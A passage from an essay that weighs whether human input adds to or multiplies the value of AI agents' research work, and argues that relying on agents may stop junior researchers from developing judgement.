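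The evidence so far suggests that each view is right about some kinds of work. Human ideas made no difference to agents that had good benchmarks, as the additive view predicts once AI does most of the work. Senior engineers' advantage over juniors in using coding agents fits the multiplicative view. In mathematics, AI systems may soon do most of the proving, while the usefulness of the theorems still depends on people's judgement. The multiplicative view seems closer to the truth in conceptual work, where an agent's output is worth little unless somebody can tell whether it is right.

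Resolution plans to combine a staff of a few dozen people, nearly all of them experienced, with a very large budget for AI models. It does not expect to take on researchers who still need a lot of mentoring. That may be the best policy for one organisation, but if every organisation adopted it, the supply of experienced researchers would eventually run out.

Agents could make it harder for people to develop research judgement. People have usually developed it by running small experiments and learning which ones were worth running, and agents now do these experiments for a few dollars an hour. A field that expects to need people with good judgement in five years may have to pay junior researchers to do work that an agent could do more cheaply, so that they can develop that judgement.
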